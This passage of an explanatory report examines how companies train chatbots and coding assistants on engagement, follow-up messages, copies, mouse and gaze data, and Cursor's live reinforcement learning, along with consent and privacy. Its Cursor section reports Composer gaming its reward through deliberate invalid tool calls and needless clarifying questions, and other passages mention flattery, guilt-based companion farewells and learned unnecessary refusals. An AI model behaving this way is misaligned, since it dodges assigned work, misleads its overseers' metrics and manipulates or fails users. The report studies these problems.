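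These results suggest that early ratings overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later, and that return visits may partly measure attachment. They do not show how Meta's training affected users, because the researchers set the schedule of conversations and adjusted the model's warmth directly instead of training it on engagement.

Companies can also raise engagement by pressuring users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Five of them used tactics such as guilt or fear of missing out, and these increased engagement, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The p(continue) signal would count such a reply as a success if the user kept talking, and a friendly farewell as a failure if the user left. P[Love], in contrast, rewarded goodbyes. Nie and colleagues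 do not report manipulative farewells from Meta's characters, but they did not track them.

Evidence about long-term use is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged reported slightly lower wellbeing, mostly because they spent less time with others in person. But the survey cannot show whether heavy use came first, since people who already see less of others may turn to chatbots. Almost two-thirds of the participants also did not complete the second survey.

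Other studies found no harm, or some benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had 183 participants either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier work in which even short-term use reduced loneliness, and argues that heavy use alone cannot explain how people fare.

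Thumbs ratings have a similar weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of Anthropic's Claude in conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but above average when users had come to believe something false. A user who still holds a false belief can't mark the conversation down for it, though one who made a bad decision may come to regret it.

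Engagement is therefore evidence that people want a product, and a sudden drop in engagement can reveal a fault. A company would have to measure separately whether the product is good for them, preferably weeks later and among people who stopped using it as well as those who stayed.

### Consent, filtering and privacy

Han and colleagues say little about consent. An internal compliance board judged that their study posed minimal risk, and the team analysed de-identified conversations under Meta's terms of service. They do not mention asking users for separate permission or telling people in the live test that Meta had tuned the chatbot to attract Love reactions.

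Nie and colleagues describe more safeguards. Automated checks look for high-risk identifiers, and other filters screen for unsafe content, before conversations reach annotators or training. The stated aim is to let no personally identifying information through. The paper gives no error rate for these checks, and a conversation can reveal who someone is without containing a name or phone number. Neither paper explains how long Meta keeps the conversations, whether it excludes those of minors, or how a user could refuse.

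Contractors have described less thorough filtering. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reports Business Insider's interviews with four people hired to review conversations with Meta's AI. They had seen real names, phone numbers and explicit photos, and said unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in other clients' projects. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, but that some personalisation projects permit access to personal information. The contractors may not have worked on the characters, so their account does not directly contradict Nie and colleagues.

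Meta has disclosed the general practice. In *Privacy Matters* (2023), Meta told users that people and automated systems review interactions with its AI. While Nie and colleagues were training their characters, Axios reported in *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) that Meta could train on AI chats and let only users in Brazil and Europe opt out. Other users could delete their chats with Meta AI, which kept them out of future training but could not undo past training. Meta did not announce until April 2025, in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), that it would soon begin training on such chats in the European Union. The last version of the characters in the paper dates from March 2025.

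Meta has told users less about which of their actions count as feedback. Facebook's December 2025 privacy policy lists feedback given to AI among the information the company collects (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). In its overview of training data, Meta says that it uses people's interactions with its AI and that some data carries labels such as human ratings, but it does not mention that sending another message within ten minutes can serve as a label. Unlike users who knowingly react to an answer with a heart, those who just keep chatting have little reason to think they are rating anything.

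## Reward models built from chat logs, clicks and mouse movements

Meta's training data came from its own users, and outsiders cannot examine it. Other researchers have tested how much a model can learn from signals weaker than a heart or a thumbs-up, such as a user's next message, the answers they copy, or their mouse and eye movements.

### Conversations that users agreed to publish

Companies seldom release their users' chats, so researchers collect conversations by offering free chatbots. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations with OpenAI's models and was later enlarged as WildChat-4.8M. Neither dataset includes ratings, so researchers have to infer whether a user liked an answer by looking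 at what the user wrote next.

The people in these logs differ from typical users. Most visitors to the LMSYS site were hobbyists and researchers trying the latest models. WildChat's users found the chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, or through links on Reddit, and did not need an account. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make elsewhere. Automatic filters flagged more than 10% of WildChat's user messages as toxic.

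### How often the next message is a judgement

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated 109 of these conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. They marked every user message after the first as praise, negative feedback or neither. Negative feedback included rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, correcting it, and asking for something it had left out. Praise was rare. After dropping one mislabelled conversation, they found feedback of either kind in the user's second message in 43 of the 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of the 34 from WildChat. From the user's fifth message on, almost every user message contained feedback: 24 of 25 in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat.

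*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found far less feedback in 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. An AI model classed 82% of them as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of feedback. If a user asks the chatbot to label a chart's axis, Liu and colleagues count that as a complaint about the first chart. Peng and colleagues told their model to treat a follow-up question as neutral unless the user clearly expressed an attitude. Liu and colleagues also took their LMSYS conversations from a set in which earlier researchers had found feedback.

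Feedback is hard to detect automatically, even under the broader definition. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their annotated conversations, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A training set labelled by such a model contains the model's errors as well as the users' inconsistency.

Praise can also be a misleading training signal. In both datasets, prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were praising the chatbot for a successful jailbreak, which means getting a model to produce something it should refuse. A model trained to earn such praise would learn to comply with jailbreaks.

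### Training on complaints

Liu and colleagues tried two ways of training on this feedback. The simpler method treats praised answers as good and criticised answers as bad, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, as Williams and colleagues did in their simulations. The other method uses the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the logs, read the original answer and the complaint and wrote a better answer, which a smaller model learned to imitate. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered the same prompts without seeing the complaints, and answered a random selection of prompts.

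The table shows the results for two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, trained on WildChat. GPT-4 graded them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
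| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Addressing the complaint gave the best results on the short questions but did worse than ignoring it on the long ones. With LMSYS data, doing so helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that a complaint often reveals a wish the user had not stated. A model trained on such cases learns to guess at these wishes, which helps with a vague question but can make it worse at following detailed instructions.

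Most of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, with or without feedback. Zheng and colleagues found something similar in 2023. They trained one model on 39,000 conversations in which users had upvoted an open model's answer, and another on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, chosen without regard to votes. The second model scored higher on MT-Bench, 6.03 against 5.86, so selecting for upvotes did not make up for weaker answers.

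### A reward model from 186,000 reactions

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, using English and Chinese conversations from WildChat-4.8M. Their pipeline first removes conversations that depend on images, outside documents or web searches. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then classifies the user's reaction in each follow-up message as rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement, or clear satisfaction. It defaults to neutral unless the evidence is strong.

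Two further steps correct the labels. First, the pipeline relabels a neutral message as positive if it closely resembles a message with positive feedback within two turns of it. This added about 12,300 positive examples, and the assumption held in 18 of 20 checked cases. Second, the pipeline looks for users who complained when the chatbot had rightly refused a harmful request, which corrected 572 labels. It then discards the remaining neutral messages, leaving about 186,000 examples.

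The labels combine users' judgements with those of gpt-oss-120b. When a user's message is unclear, the instructions allow the model to label it by the quality of the answer, counting a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. It is unclear how many labels were assigned this way.

The four remaining classes are ordered from 1 for rejection to 4 for satisfaction, but the steps between them need not be equal. Peng and colleagues therefore use ordinal regression, in which the reward model estimates the probabilities that the user's reaction is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is one plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. The loss adds up the errors on the three estimates, so it is larger when the prediction is further off. In this example, it is 0.72 if the reaction was in class 3 and 3.32 if it was in class 1. Unlike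 a Bradley-Terry score, this reward has a fixed scale, so a developer can compare answers to different prompts.

The figures compare the larger of the two resulting models, which has 8 billion parameters, with eight reward models trained mostly on preference pairs. They are percentages of correct choices, except on PPE's correctness test, where the reward model has to pick the best of several answers.

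| Benchmark | WildReward | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward came first on correctness and on RM-Bench's hard questions, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Those results fit its training data, which contains many complaints about mistakes. It came only fifth of nine at predicting human preferences, which is surprising for a model trained on real users' reactions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because WildReward started from Qwen3, a newer model than the others used. A fairer test would compare WildReward with a Qwen3 model trained on ordinary preference pairs.

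The 572 corrected labels make up only about 0.3% of the data, but they had a large effect on the model's behaviour. In an experiment with the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version, including the correction raised the model's score for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer from 29% to 90%, but lowered its score for preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request from 97% to 72%. The correction thus taught the model to favour refusals, including some unnecessary ones.

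Peng and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size and found that those drawn from ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models. WildChat has no accounts, however, so a "user" here is an anonymised IP address, which people may share or change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the number of conversations and addresses late in WildChat-4.8M, and used only conversations from before September 2024. More users also bring more varied prompts, so the gain may not come from a wider range of judgements.

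The reward model was also useful for training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. Llama was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model, ArmoRM, chose the pairs. The average reached only 58.6 when the original model wrote all the answers in advance, so on-policy data mattered here as well.

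### Why a missing copy is not a negative judgement

Clicks and copies contain no words to interpret, unlike follow-up messages, and they are recorded only when the user acts. Wang and colleagues, in their work on clicks, copies and skips, use copying as the main example. They assume that a user who copies an answer liked it, but a missing copy is ambiguous, and how ambiguous depends on the answer. People often copy a useful fact into a document, but they rarely copy a remark from a casual chat, even if they enjoyed it. If a developer counts every uncopied answer as bad, the reward model will learn to give casual conversation lower scores.

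Wang and colleagues split the answers into four groups, according to whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was "active", meaning ready to copy an answer they liked. Suppose users like 60 of 100 factual answers and 60 of 100 chatty ones, but are active for 80% of the factual answers and 10% of the chatty ones. If liking an answer and being active are independent within each kind, the groups look like this:

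| Group | Copied? | Factual answers | Chatty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, active | Yes | 48 | 6 |
| Disliked, active | No | 32 | 4 |
| Liked, passive | No | 12 | 54 |
| Disliked, passive | No | 8 | 36 |

The developer sees only whether someone copied the answer. Using the copy rate as the approval rate gives 48% for the factual answers and 6% for the chatty ones, although actual approval is 60% for both. Similar selection bias distorts thumbs ratings, but here users who don't copy the answer are counted as disapproving of it.

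The correction uses two models. One predicts the probability p that the user likes an answer, and becomes the reward model. The other predicts the probability t that the user is active. If nobody copied the answer, the probability that the user nevertheless liked it is

w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The value of w is 0.12/0.52, or 23%, for a factual answer and 0.54/0.94, or 57%, for a chatty one. The user not copying the answer is therefore strong evidence against a factual answer but almost no evidence against a chatty one.

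The usual loss for an uncopied answer is −ln(1 − p), which pushes p towards zero. The corrected loss is

−w ln p − (1 − w) ln(1 − p)

which pushes p towards w. Copied answers still count as fully liked. In the example, the 48 copied factual answers plus 23% of the other 52 make 60, and the 6 copied chatty answers plus 57% of the other 94 also make 60, so the bias disappears. In training, the developer doesn't know p and t in advance. The procedure estimates the groups from the current predictions, updates both models, and repeats.

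Wang and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are right. This condition is hard to meet because the copying rate alone gives only the product of p and t. A copying rate of 48% could mean that users like 60% of answers and are active 80% of the time, or the reverse. The models must use patterns in the prompts and answers to distinguish p from t.

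The correction worked fairly well in experiments. The researchers took three datasets with known quality labels, hid most of the labels by simulating which users would copy which answers, and measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained. On UltraFeedback, the corrected model explained 52%, the best rival method 48%, and a model that treated every uncopied answer as bad only 15%. The correction helped most when few satisfied users copied answers and much less when nearly all did. However, all the user behavior in these tests was simulated. Real users also copy by accident, and the method counts every copy as approval.

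### Cursor and gaze

Mouse and eye movements can be recorded without users deliberately giving feedback. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to question chatbots about topics they knew little about. About ten times a second, the study's website recorded the cursor's position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking. The dataset contains 1,336 tasks from 59 workers. In 695 of the tasks, workers saw two models' answers side by side and said which they preferred.

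The researchers then tried to predict those preferences. A model that read only the text was right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the text but not trained on the workers' choices, was right 53% of the time. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, reached 64% using features such as how far down each answer the worker had read and for how long. Its accuracy fell to 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. Workers had to move the mouse into a long answer to scroll through it, so the cursor followed their reading. Gaze was more informative for short answers, which didn't require scrolling.

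The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features by looking at all the data, including the examples they later tested the model on. Without that selection, the accuracy was 61%, still higher than with the text alone.

Next, they used the predictions to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini graded the models' answers on a ten-point scale before and after this training.

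| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of prediction | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |

The gains have a standard error of about 0.05. The mouse data produced the largest gain by a clear margin, even though it did not give the most accurate predictions. Chang and colleagues suspect that the most accurate predictor had overfitted to noise in the gaze data. Surprisingly, training on choices predicted from the mouse data also worked better than training on the stated choices themselves. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the predictions came with confidence levels that could be used in training, and the stated choices did not.

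Twenty-seven people completed 80% of the tasks, so the results may reflect their habits. Human graders checked only one of the eight models, on 30 prompts, and did not test the mouse-only version that had done best. They preferred the model trained on mouse and gaze data to its earlier version, but saw no such improvement from text alone. The method also needs a person to read every answer it scores, so unlike an ordinary reward model, it cannot grade the thousands of new answers that reinforcement learning produces.

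### How noisy feedback can still improve a model

Liu and colleagues call user feedback "noisy as a learning signal", while the three later studies report gains from it. This is partly because random errors cancel out across many signals. If each signal points to the better of two answers 64% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of nine signals will be right 81% of the time. A reward model similarly averages out errors when it learns from thousands of reactions to similar answers. Rewriting a single answer to satisfy one complaint doesn't, and the complaint may be mistaken or reflect one person's taste.

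Collecting more data does not cancel out errors that all point the same way. If users regularly praise jailbreaks or complain about proper refusals, more of their feedback only reinforces the wrong behavior. That is why correcting 572 labels could matter so much in a set of 186,000. More data also cannot fix the similar error that arises when nobody copies chatty answers, but a model of who tends to copy can.

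The studies also measured their gains against different alternatives. Liu and colleagues found that complaints often added nothing when a model could already imitate a stronger one. Peng and colleagues compared their reward model with other reward models and with no further training, and Wang and colleagues compared their correction with cruder ways of handling the same simulated clicks. Feedback can beat the alternatives in these last two studies and still be less useful than good answers from a better model. Some of WildReward's gain may also come from the judgement of gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the labels.

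### What participants agreed to

WildChat asked users for consent twice. The first screen said the operators could collect conversations and technical details about the user's device, use them for research, service improvement and product development, share or publish them, and keep them as long as necessary. The second asked users to confirm that their data "may be published or shared". People who refused could not use the chatbot. LMSYS relied on the terms of use that visitors had to accept on its website. As *Value Portrait* (2025) notes, the LMSYS dataset's licence allows commercial model development and forbids attempts to identify anyone.

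*Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, even though users had agreed to publication and Zhao and colleagues had run software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. Published logs are also hard to withdraw. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser extension for donating chats to an open dataset. It has a "do not share" button and lets contributors request deletion, but its terms warn that someone has probably saved an older copy by then. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) gave more deliberate consent. They used their right under European data protection law to request their own ChatGPT records, including the answers they had rated, and donated them after the researchers had explained the risks.

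Wang and colleagues simulated the clicks, so they tracked no one. Chang and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board and asked each worker for consent before recording. Their website stored no video, and they removed the workers' identities before releasing the data.

As with Meta's use of continued chats, a person who agrees to be recorded may not know what counts as feedback. Someone who writes "no, in Python" to a chatbot sends the message deliberately, but to get help rather than to grade the previous answer. WildChat's terms were broad enough to cover training on that message, but they did not explain that a model might turn it into a satisfaction score.

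Users can choose not to rate an answer, but they produce cursor movements just by reading it. A person may linger on an answer because it is good or because it is confusing. The tracking software records the same pause either way, and the user cannot correct a wrong interpretation. Someone who agrees to have their conversations stored has not necessarily agreed to let the company infer preferences from how they read. To consent to that, users would need to know which movements the company records and what it infers from them, and be able to refuse without losing access to the chatbot.

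Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. Their study offers no evidence that any chatbot company trains on such data. Eye tracking would be noticeable, because a web page needs the user's permission to use the camera. Mouse movements, which were the more useful signal, can be tracked without a permission prompt.

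## Cursor's training on accepted, rejected and kept code

Programmers who write code with an AI assistant accept or reject the code it offers many times an hour, which gives a clearer signal than a mouse pointer resting on an answer. The code editor Cursor has used these decisions to train two models. Tab suggests the next edit while someone types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole tasks. SpaceX bought Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on November 30, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

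### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson and colleagues put the total at more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Each time, the model must decide whether to show a suggestion, because the code so far sometimes doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion interrupts their work.

GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, once used a second, much simpler model to filter suggestions. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. When the filter's score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, so it built that decision into the reward.

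In a simplified version of that reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows suggestions above that threshold and no others.

For any other threshold t, the reward can be set to 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. The average reward is then p − t, where p is the chance of acceptance, so a developer who wanted at least a 40% chance would use 0.6 and −0.4. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rewards. Cursor's example treats an unwanted suggestion as a third as harmful as a wanted one is helpful. If there were no penalty for rejection, the threshold would be zero and the model would learn to interrupt constantly.

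Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there. Tab does not output p as a number, but Jackson and colleagues presume that it forms some internal estimate of it, or at least learns whether p is above the threshold.

### Why fresh data requires a new release

Training follows the policy gradient, which has a simple form:

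gradient of average reward = average of [reward × gradient of ln π(action | state)]

The state is the programmer's code at that moment, the action is showing a particular suggestion or showing none, and π(action | state) is the probability that the model takes that action. Changing the weights in the direction of the gradient of ln π makes the action more likely, so training raises the probability of an action with a positive reward and lowers it for one with a negative reward.

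Suppose the model shows a suggestion half the time, and one adjustable number sets this probability through the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each acceptance contributes 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 to the gradient, each rejection contributes −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125, and showing nothing contributes 0. If programmers accept the suggestion 15% of the time when they see it, the average contribution is −0.025, and a step of size 10 lowers the chance of showing it from 50% to 44%. If they accept it 45% of the time, the average is 0.05, and the same step raises the chance to 62%.

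This works only if the model keeps behaving somewhat randomly. If it completely stopped showing a certain suggestion, programmers could not accept it, so the model would never learn that they now wanted it.

The formula also requires on-policy data. After the first of these updates, the model shows the suggestion 44% of the time, but the stored examples come from a model that showed it 50% of the time. Cursor therefore releases the updated model and collects new responses before taking the next step. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough for roughly 25 to 33 million requests at Tab's average traffic.

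The signal is also noisy because each request produces one suggestion and one user response. This rules out methods that compare several answers to the same prompt, as RLinf explains in its open reproduction. RLinf used an algorithm that limits how much one update can change the model, and proposes trying such training first on users who opt in to experiments. Jackson and colleagues do not mention an opt-in group for Tab.

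The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Cursor did not publish the accept rate itself. The table is based on the assumptions that the old model's rate was 30% and that both models received the same number of requests.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Rejected | 70 | 49 |
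| Total reward | 5.0 | 10.6 |

Programmers accept about as many suggestions as before. This holds for any starting accept rate, because 0.79 × 1.28 is almost exactly 1. The improvement is that interruptions fall by 30% in this example. The accept rate is close to what the training rewarded, so the result does not show whether people finished their work sooner or wrote better code.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

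Cursor trains Composer mostly in simulation. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi 2.5, a model with downloadable weights. Cursor trained Kimi 2.5 further on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning with simulated versions of Cursor's coding tools.

The user is the hardest part to simulate. A developer can have another model play the user, but that model's mistakes about people then become part of the training. Jackson and colleagues, who described "real-time RL" in March 2026, say its main attraction is that it uses real sessions and so needs no model of the user.

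Each cycle begins with a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that is already in service. Software in the editor records how users respond to it, and Cursor collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from these sessions. Cursor then converts the responses into rewards and calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights. It runs automated tests on the updated version, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the update and the next cycle can begin.

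The whole process takes about five hours, so users may work with several versions of the model in a day. This speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Cursor expects that older data would make it easier to train a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy enough that Cursor needs large batches to detect any progress.

People have far less time to notice unwanted patterns in Cursor's models than in Meta's characters, which go weeks between versions. Cursor therefore has to rely much more on automated tests and monitoring, although it can also replace a bad version quickly.

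For Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these results from an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 10% of follow-ups had expressed dissatisfaction, the new figure would be about 9.7%. That is a small gain for any one user, though it could mean many fewer complaints across a popular product. The shorter wait may explain some of the gain, because people may complain less when they get an answer sooner.

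Cursor also has to detect dissatisfaction, and GPT-4o-mini did this poorly on the chat logs that Liu and colleagues studied. Detection errors matter less in a comparison of two versions of a model, as long as they are equally common for both.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer learned to exploit its reward in at least two ways. Cursor originally discarded examples in which a tool call, such as a request to read a file, was invalid. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task, because it would never receive a negative reward for a discarded example.

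Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, which is worse than the 0 effectively earned by an example discarded for a broken call. Training never rewarded broken calls directly, but each penalty made the failed attempt less likely, and some other action had to become more likely because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

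The second hack was harder to spot because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing any. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward would eventually make another question a worse choice than an edit, and without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, but did not publish the new formula. One possible fix is a small penalty for each question. With the same invented rewards, a penalty of 0.2 would make an edit worthwhile at a 40% chance of success instead of 50%.

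Both hacks exploit the rule that makes Tab stay silent, which is that doing nothing earns a reward of zero. That rule works well when the programmer has not asked for anything, but it also lets an agent avoid an assigned task without penalty.

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object, so each attempt alerts the company to a flaw.

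That is convincing for failures that users can see and dislike. It is less convincing for faults they don't notice, or for behaviour they enjoy, such as the flattery that raised GPT-4o's ratings in OpenAI's A/B test. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This is true by definition, but whether the reward does capture what users want is an open question.

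### What kept code measures

A programmer may keep flawed code only because fixing it is too much trouble. Suppose Composer writes 200 lines that work but duplicate a function the project already has. Cleaning them up would take an hour, so the programmer leaves them in, and a reward based on whether code is kept would score them as good code.

The objection is weaker for Tab. A programmer who accepts a nearly correct line and changes one word probably still saves time, and Tab only has to decide whether a suggestion is better than none. An agent's edits involve larger choices, and their faults can take months to appear. At the time of Cursor's post, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon to reveal a security flaw or a hard-to-maintain design.

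Comparing two versions of the model removes this bias only if their code is equally hard to fix. Long, tangled edits take more effort to undo, so they might persist more often, and training on persistence could favour them. Cursor has published no evidence that this happened to Composer, but its A/B results could not rule it out. The share of dissatisfied follow-ups is a useful second measure, since people can complain about code they keep. Tests written by someone else, or a review of the code some weeks later, would be stronger checks.

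Continued use is ambiguous for similar reasons. In *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a model that Cursor helped to train, one programmer who had been using the model after reaching a usage limit called it sloppy and reported doing a lot of cleanup.

Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will give feedback less often, perhaps only every few hours, but will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on the interactions of the people who work there.

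### What Privacy Mode covers

To train on accepted and rejected suggestions, Cursor also needs the code in which they appeared. A setting called Privacy Mode determines whether Cursor may keep that code and train on it.

The setting does not stop code from leaving the user's machine. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, every request goes through Cursor's servers, even when customers pay a model provider directly and use their own access key. What changes is mainly storage and training:

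| | Privacy Mode on | Privacy Mode off |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | Prompts and relevant code go to Cursor and the model's provider | The same |
| Storing | Limited: temporary file caches, an index of the codebase, and data that a feature needs | Cursor may also store code, prompts and editor actions |
| Training | None by Cursor or model providers | Cursor may train its models on the stored data |

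The index consists of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of code) and details such as file names. Cursor uploads the code in small chunks to compute the embeddings and then discards the text. Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* explains that for Cloud Agents, which work on a remote machine, Cursor stores encrypted copies of the repositories they work on and deletes them when the agent finishes.

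With Privacy Mode on, Cursor relies on zero-data-retention agreements with model providers, but these have exceptions. Cursor or a provider may keep data for investigation if an automated check flags possible abuse. Providers must retain data for some models, which stay off until an administrator approves them. The agreements also do not apply to customers who use their own access keys.

ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured a version of the overview dated September 3, 2026, and last checked the page on October 21. With Privacy Mode off, that version lets Cursor store and train on "codebase data, prompts, editor actions, code snippets, and other code data and actions". This list is broad, but it is more informative than Meta's overview of its training data because it includes users' actions as well as their words. Cursor also explains in blog posts how it turns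 accepted and kept code into rewards. The June 2026 text set no time limit on storing this data.

Cursor is less clear about who has Privacy Mode on by default. Its help page, *Privacy and data*, says in one place that all team members do and in another that Enterprise teams do. An excerpt from Cursor's security page, archived by ConductAtlas, also says all team members, and adds that people on the free and Pro plans can use the setting too. *Privacy and Data Governance* warns companies that employees' personal accounts might not have it on, so individual users need to check their settings. A company can enforce Privacy Mode for its team, but that does not protect code that an employee opens with a personal account.

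Cursor treats a request as private if it arrives without the marker that indicates the user's privacy setting, according to a passage from Cursor's security page that a user quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*.

If most company teams have Privacy Mode on, these defaults also skew the training data toward individuals, whose projects and habits may differ from those of large companies. A company that wanted its own version of Composer would presumably have to let Cursor train on its data.

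Some users in the Grok 4.5 thread were open to sharing their data. One had turned Privacy Mode off in the hope of improving future models. Another was tempted to do the same for personal projects, but wanted a separate setting for each repository so that work code stayed private.

### Cursor data under SpaceX

SpaceX benefited from Cursor's data before it owned the company. In *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, the blogger onyxdigital traced the arrangement through SpaceX's filings. In April 2026, SpaceX took an option to buy Cursor and agreed to supply computing power while the two companies improved existing models, including Grok, and developed new ones. In June, SpaceX confirmed that it would buy Anysphere for $60 billion in stock, and Fortune (2026) quoted SpaceX as saying that the joint training had been under way for months.

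The result was Grok 4.5, which SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, launched on July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) mentions supplemental training on "anonymized Cursor workflow data". Cursor said this data amounted to trillions of tokens. The purchase did not close until August 14, so the two companies were still separate during this training.

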